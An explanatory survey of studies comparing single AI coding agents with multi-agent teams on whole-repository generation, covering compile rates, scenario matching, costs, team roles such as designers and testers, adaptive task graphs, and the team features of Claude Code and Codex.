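Most BCVPP projects are short enough for one model to write in a single reply, so they barely test the problem teams are supposed to solve. Whole repositories are a better test because their code can outgrow a model's context window and they have enough separate parts to occupy several agents. In the comparisons so far, teams do best on the larger projects. On smaller ones, they often cost more to run without producing a better program, and some ways of dividing the work make the program worse.

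### Twelve Java repositories

Donato and colleagues compared GPT-5 working alone with two teams of agents that ran on the same model. They took the 1,000 most popular Java repositories that appeared on GitHub in 2025, after GPT-5's training data ended, and sorted them into four groups by size and complexity. They picked three at random from each group. The trivial projects average about 740 lines of code and the complex ones around 100,000. The twelve include a PDF library and a rate limiter, which restricts how many requests each user can send to a service.

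Few repositories come with a written specification, so GPT-5 produced one for each project from its introductory file and the comments in its code. The researchers checked that these specifications explained what the software does without revealing its classes or method signatures. Three systems then built every project five times:

- GPT-5 alone received the specification and wrote the code directly.
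- In the sequential team, a planning agent turned the specification into an ordered list of tasks and created agents with suitable roles. Each agent wrote its code and passed a summary to the next one.
- The team with review worked in the same way, but another agent then compared the finished code with the specification and listed what was missing. The planning agent turned that list into new tasks, and the cycle could repeat up to ten times.

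| System | Classes that compile | Matched scenarios | Average cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 31% | 61% | $0.20 to $0.28 |
| Sequential team | 22% | 55% | $0.71 to $1.40 |
| Team with review | 40% | 78% | $0.56 to $1.05 |

A scenario is a behaviour the specification requires, such as rejecting a request from a user who has reached the limit. The table gives the share of the original program's scenarios that also appear in the generated program.

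The sequential team did worse than GPT-5 alone on both measures and cost 3.5 to 5 times as much. The team with review did better than either, but review wasn't the only difference between the teams. Donato and colleagues built the team with review on ChatDev 2.0, and it used fewer tokens than the sequential team in every group, despite repeating its cycle many times. They attribute the lower token use to how the platform defines roles in its prompts, which may also have affected code quality.

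The results also varied with the size of the project:

| Project group | Scenarios, GPT-5 alone | Scenarios, sequential team | Scenarios, team with review | Lines written by the team with review, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 94% | 58% | 86% | 85% |
| Simple | 56% | 58% | 67% | 7% |
| Moderate | 32% | 69% | 85% | 3% |
| Complex | 61% | 34% | 72% | 1% |

GPT-5 alone did best on the trivial projects, where the teams tended to add layers and features nobody had requested. The team with review led in the other three groups, by 11, 53 and 11 percentage points. With only three projects in each group, one unusual repository could account for much of the 53-point gap.

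The last column shows a more basic problem, which is that the generated programs stayed small even when the originals were very large. The team with review wrote about 640 lines for a trivial project and 1,000 to 1,150 for all the others, including those whose originals had 100,000 lines. Its plans grew from about 30 tasks to 52, but each task produced only 21 to 24 lines in every group. At that rate, a team would need more than 4,000 tasks to write 100,000 lines. Some of the original code consists of old workarounds that a new program wouldn't need, but Donato and colleagues also found that the generated projects lacked important components and much of the error handling.

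### Resembling the original program

Donato and colleagues couldn't run the original projects' tests on the new code, because tests call classes and methods by name, and a program written from a description will usually name them differently. So they measured how closely the new code resembled the original.

To match scenarios, Claude Code described the behaviours that each program's code seemed to contain, and ChatGPT looked for the ones they shared. Neither model had to run the programs, and Donato and colleagues warn that a match doesn't mean the behaviour works. Suppose a generated rate limiter blocks users when they reach their request limit but never resets the count. It could match the scenario for rejecting excess requests, even though it would lock users out permanently. Because a match requires so little, a program with 1% of the original's code can match 72% of its scenarios.

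They also used JPlag, a plagiarism detector for programs, to compare the code. The average similarity was 0.21 for GPT-5 alone, 0.33 for the sequential team and 0.43 for the team with review. But a correct program with a different structure would score low, and a near-copy with one reversed comparison could score high and still fail.

The calculation also ignores classes that the team never wrote, because it pairs each generated class with the most similar class in the original and averages the results. Larger repositories offer more possible matches, which may explain why GPT-5's similarity score rose from 0.08 on trivial projects to 0.43 on complex ones even though the model wrote a smaller share of the complex programs.

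The compile rate is more informative, because code that doesn't compile can't run. The team with review had the best rate, but 60% of its classes still didn't compile. In Java, one such class normally stops the whole build. The reviewing agent only read the code, so it could notice a missing requirement but had no compiler messages to show it a missing import or a call with the wrong arguments. The summaries that agents passed on didn't prevent these errors either. They named between 84% and 91% of the changed files, but an agent needs the exact method signatures to write a call that compiles.

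Compiling the code after each round would have taken little compute and located many of these errors. GPT-5 alone had no compiler either, so the study compares a team with one model's first draft. A single coding agent that can compile, test and correct its work would be a stronger baseline. The team with review cost roughly three to four times as much as GPT-5 alone, and the difference would pay for several rounds of corrections by a single agent.

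### What CodePori's users found

People who try to use a program will notice faults that a similarity score doesn't detect. For the latest version of *CodePori*, 118 students each gave the system descriptions of five projects they had chosen themselves, 590 in total. A quarter of the projects were games.

CodePori has six agents. A Manager divides the project into modules of at most 200 lines. For each module, one developer agent writes a draft and exchanges messages with a second developer over three rounds to improve it. Two finalizer agents then revise the code against the project description, and a verification agent looks for remaining flaws. The developers also receive the code of completed modules, so later modules can fit earlier ones.

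Projects took about nine minutes on average. Simple projects often ran with little or no change, but students frequently had to fix larger ones by correcting import paths, adding missing functions or resolving conflicts between modules. In the overall ratings, 30.51% of the students rated the system poor, 20.33% rated it good and the rest chose average or fair.

In their written comments, students described familiar problems with the connections between files. One said the main limitation was "to get the generated files to work with each other". Another suspected that after a failed test, the system rewrote a file without accounting for other files that still called the old methods. Seven students mentioned forgotten classes or functions, and 14 mentioned invented features, such as a database that the program didn't need. These counts probably understate how common the faults were, since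 students chose what to write about.

Earlier versions of *CodePori* reported much more favourable results, with 89% accuracy on HumanEval and 85% on 20 complete projects. The first author ran each project's program and counted 17 of the 20 as successes, allowing small repairs such as adding a missing library or correcting a syntax error. Even under that lenient rule, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 64% to 95%.

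The survey is better evidence of what CodePori is like to use, because people other than its designers chose the projects and judged the results. But it has no single-agent baseline on the same 590 descriptions, so it can't show whether using six agents helped.

### Library size and the number of workers

Xue and colleagues provide a better comparison between a team and a single agent, because they scored the programs with hidden tests and let both run their code. NL2Repo rates 26 of its 104 libraries as easy, 46 as medium and 32 as hard, based on the size of the original. In one run with Claude Opus 4.6, the single agent scored highest on the easy libraries and used the least time and the fewest tokens. On the medium libraries, it scored slightly higher than the AECP team, but the team finished sooner. The AECP team scored highest on the hard libraries.

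One would expect this pattern if context is the main limit. A single agent can keep the design of a small library in its context, while a team has to use tokens on agreements between its members. In a large library, the single agent's history grows longer, and the tokens the team uses on agreements become easier to justify. But scores in the main experiment often varied by several points between runs, so another run could reverse the narrow result on medium libraries.

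The results with Opus 4.8 fit this pattern. When the leader chose the team's size, the average time fell by 18.6% at the same score. The leader assigned a single worker to 39 libraries, more than a third of the benchmark, including all 26 easy ones. Three workers did not do measurably better on those 39. On the 17 libraries that got two workers, the score was 66%, compared with 63% when the researchers required three. The test doesn't show how one worker would have done on the remaining 48 libraries, because every run on those used at least three.

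In the main experiment with Opus 4.8, the AECP team passed 68% of the tests across all 104 libraries and the single agent passed 65%. If the two perform equally well on the 39 libraries above, the team's lead on the other 65 must average about five points.

### Adding a tester and a designer

The choice of roles can matter more than the number of agents. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of organising the work on 50 recent Python projects, which average 19 files and about 2,000 lines. All three used the tools of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, so the tools couldn't explain any difference between them.

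- A single agent wrote the code, tested it and repaired it.
- In a team of two, a developer wrote the whole program, and a tester then wrote tests and fixed what failed.
- In a team of three, a designer first wrote a detailed plan for the developer.

To score a program, an independent agent adapted the original project's tests to the new code. A language model then used the test results and the code to decide whether the program met each requirement. It judged each requirement three times, and a requirement counted only if all three judgments agreed. In a sample of 546 requirements, the model agreed with human experts 76% to 84% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

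| System | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 48.46% | 42.97% | 45.72% |
| Developer and tester | 45.47% | 53.50% | 49.48% |
| Designer, developer and tester | 22.63% | 32.79% | 27.71% |

On average, adding a tester raised the share of requirements met by almost four percentage points at nearly the same cost, about $6.60 per project. The effect depended on the model, with a gain of 10.5 points for Pro and a loss of three for Flash.

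Zeng and colleagues suggest that the single agent starts testing too early. It wrote its first test at about step 12, compared with step 28 for the team of two, and could then focus on small repairs and neglect other requirements. They also suspect that Pro tends to stop before finishing. Working alone, it took about 80 steps on average, while Flash took 153. If so, some of the tester's benefit may come from continuing the work after the first agent has stopped. A harness could also do this by sending a single agent back to check the requirements.

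The designer reduced the score sharply with both models. Zeng and colleagues think the developer treated the design as authoritative and copied its mistakes and omissions, even though the developer also had the original requirements. VisionCoder gives its lower agents the user's request to prevent this, but an agent that can read the request may still follow a faulty plan. With Pro, the designer also doubled the number of files for about the same amount of code, which created more connections between files that could be wrong. The extra files can't be the whole explanation, because with Flash the number of files hardly changed and the score still fell by half.

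Omissions were common in all three systems. Of the requirements the programs failed to meet, 32.4% were missing entirely and 18.1% were incomplete. The programs passed 93% of the agents' own tests but only 60% of the adapted tests. An agent that overlooks a requirement is unlikely to write a test for it.

*A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (Yin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared seven existing systems on small software projects and other tasks. In software development, OpenHands, a single agent, produced the most balanced results, and AgentOrchestra, which has a planner and several workers, was the most expensive. The systems also have different tools, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the division of work than Zeng and colleagues' experiment.

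### Plans that change during the work

A designer's mistakes do less damage if the team can correct the plan. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* introduces LATTE, a system in which the lead starts with a graph of subtasks and their dependencies, and the agents revise it as they work. A worker can propose a new subtask, claim one that is ready or mark its own as complete. Only the lead can take back a stalled subtask or order an extra check.

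As in CAID, a subtask is ready once everything it depends on is complete. If F_t is the set of ready subtasks in round t and W is the set of workers, the number of workers that LATTE activates is

min(|F_t|, |W|)

LATTE would therefore activate one worker at a time for the chain of modules in the licence-plate program. If a worker found an independent subtask, such as writing the user instructions, the lead could add it to the graph and activate a second worker.

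The researchers tested five team designs, each with five agents, on three tasks: analysing a dataset, debugging a signal-processing library and extending a text-processing library. For the last task, agents had to finish two classes and write six new modules. Each design attempted each task ten times with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten times with GPT-5.2. These are the averages for the runs that finished:

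| Team design | Accuracy, all tasks | Accuracy, library extension | Tokens, library extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATTE | 80% | 40% | 98,000 |
| No leader | 74% | 27% | 194,000 |
| Leader and workers | 70% | 23% | 169,000 |
| Fixed task graph | 58% | 40% | 140,000 |
| MetaGPT | 34% | 6% | 707,000 |

On the library extension, the fixed graph was as accurate as LATTE but used more tokens. The agents knew all the required functions in advance, so they had little to discover. In debugging, where finding one fault can reveal another, LATTE scored 100% and the fixed graph 44%. A plan written entirely in advance, like VisionCoder's, therefore seems to suit a project with a complete specification better than one whose structure emerges during the work.

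The changing graph also reduced how often agents overwrote each other's work. This happened 4.3 times per run with LATTE, compared with 22.8 in the team with a leader and workers and 35.4 in the team without a leader.

The main comparison has no single-agent baseline, so it shows which team did best but not whether the tasks needed a team. The researchers acknowledge that the overhead of building the graph may outweigh its benefits on short or simple tasks that one agent could handle.

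### Agent teams in Claude Code and Codex

Commercial coding tools offer teams as an option for certain kinds of work. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature that users have to switch on. One session becomes the lead and starts several teammates, each a separate session with its own context window. The lead puts tasks on a shared list, and teammates can claim any task whose dependencies are complete. A file lock prevents two teammates from claiming the same task. Teammates can also message each other directly.

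Anthropic recommends starting with three to five teammates, giving each five or six tasks and having them edit different files. For sequential work, work with many dependencies or edits to the same file, it recommends a single session or subagents. A subagent does one job for the main agent and reports back, and it uses fewer tokens than a teammate. Anthropic suggests that new users begin with research or code review, which avoid the difficulties of writing code in parallel.

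This advice fits the experiments on dependencies and team size, but the documentation doesn't include test scores for teams and single sessions. Direct messages between agents also worked poorly in CooperBench and in Xue and colleagues' experiments. The task list and separate files should prevent some of those failures, but they can't ensure that two modules handle their shared data consistently.

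Users can attach a script that runs whenever a teammate marks a task as complete and can send the work back if it finds a problem, such as a failed test. A teammate can be told to plan before it edits anything, but Claude Code approves the plan automatically, without review by the lead. In MaCTG, the Team Leader corrects the module plans. Anthropic acknowledges that teammates sometimes forget to mark tasks as complete, which blocks other tasks, and that the lead may stop early or start writing code instead of waiting.

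For larger jobs, Anthropic offers dynamic workflows, in which Claude can write a procedure that runs many subagents and checks their findings against each other.

According to a May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked. It came with a general-purpose agent, a "worker" for writing and fixing code, and an "explorer" that mostly reads. By default, up to six agents could be open at once, and a subagent couldn't start its own subagents. OpenAI explains that subagents keep test logs and other bulky output away from the main agent, which receives only summaries. Since September 2026, OpenAI has offered developers the Codex harness, including its coordination of subagents, as a managed service (*Introducing the Agents API*, 2026).

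Both products have flatter hierarchies than VisionCoder or MaCTG. Claude Code's teammates can't create teams of their own, and Codex's default settings allow only one level below the main agent. A hierarchy of Team Leader, Module Leaders, Function Coordinators and Coders would need three levels below the top.

### As single agents improve

A better model improves the single agent as well as the team, so the size at which a team becomes worthwhile can change. Xue and colleagues' results on Doc2Repo, a set of 50 Python projects, suggest that the strongest model has the least to gain:

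| Model | Single agent | AECP team |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55% | 66% |
| GLM-5.2 | 51% | 57% |

The gains don't follow the single agent's score exactly, since Sonnet 5 gained more than GLM-5.2. Differences of one to three points are within the normal variation between runs.

Xue and colleagues also let Opus 4.8 reason longer before acting. On NL2Repo, this raised the single agent's score from 65% to 67% and the AECP team's from 68% to 69%. For this model, extra reasoning helped a single agent about as much as adding two more agents did, and the single agent with extra reasoning produced 23% fewer tokens than the team without it.

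The Java and Python comparisons used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, both from 2025, and single agents have improved considerably since then. A single agent can probably now handle some of the projects that were too large for one in 2025, so a current team would have to outperform it on larger repositories to show an advantage.
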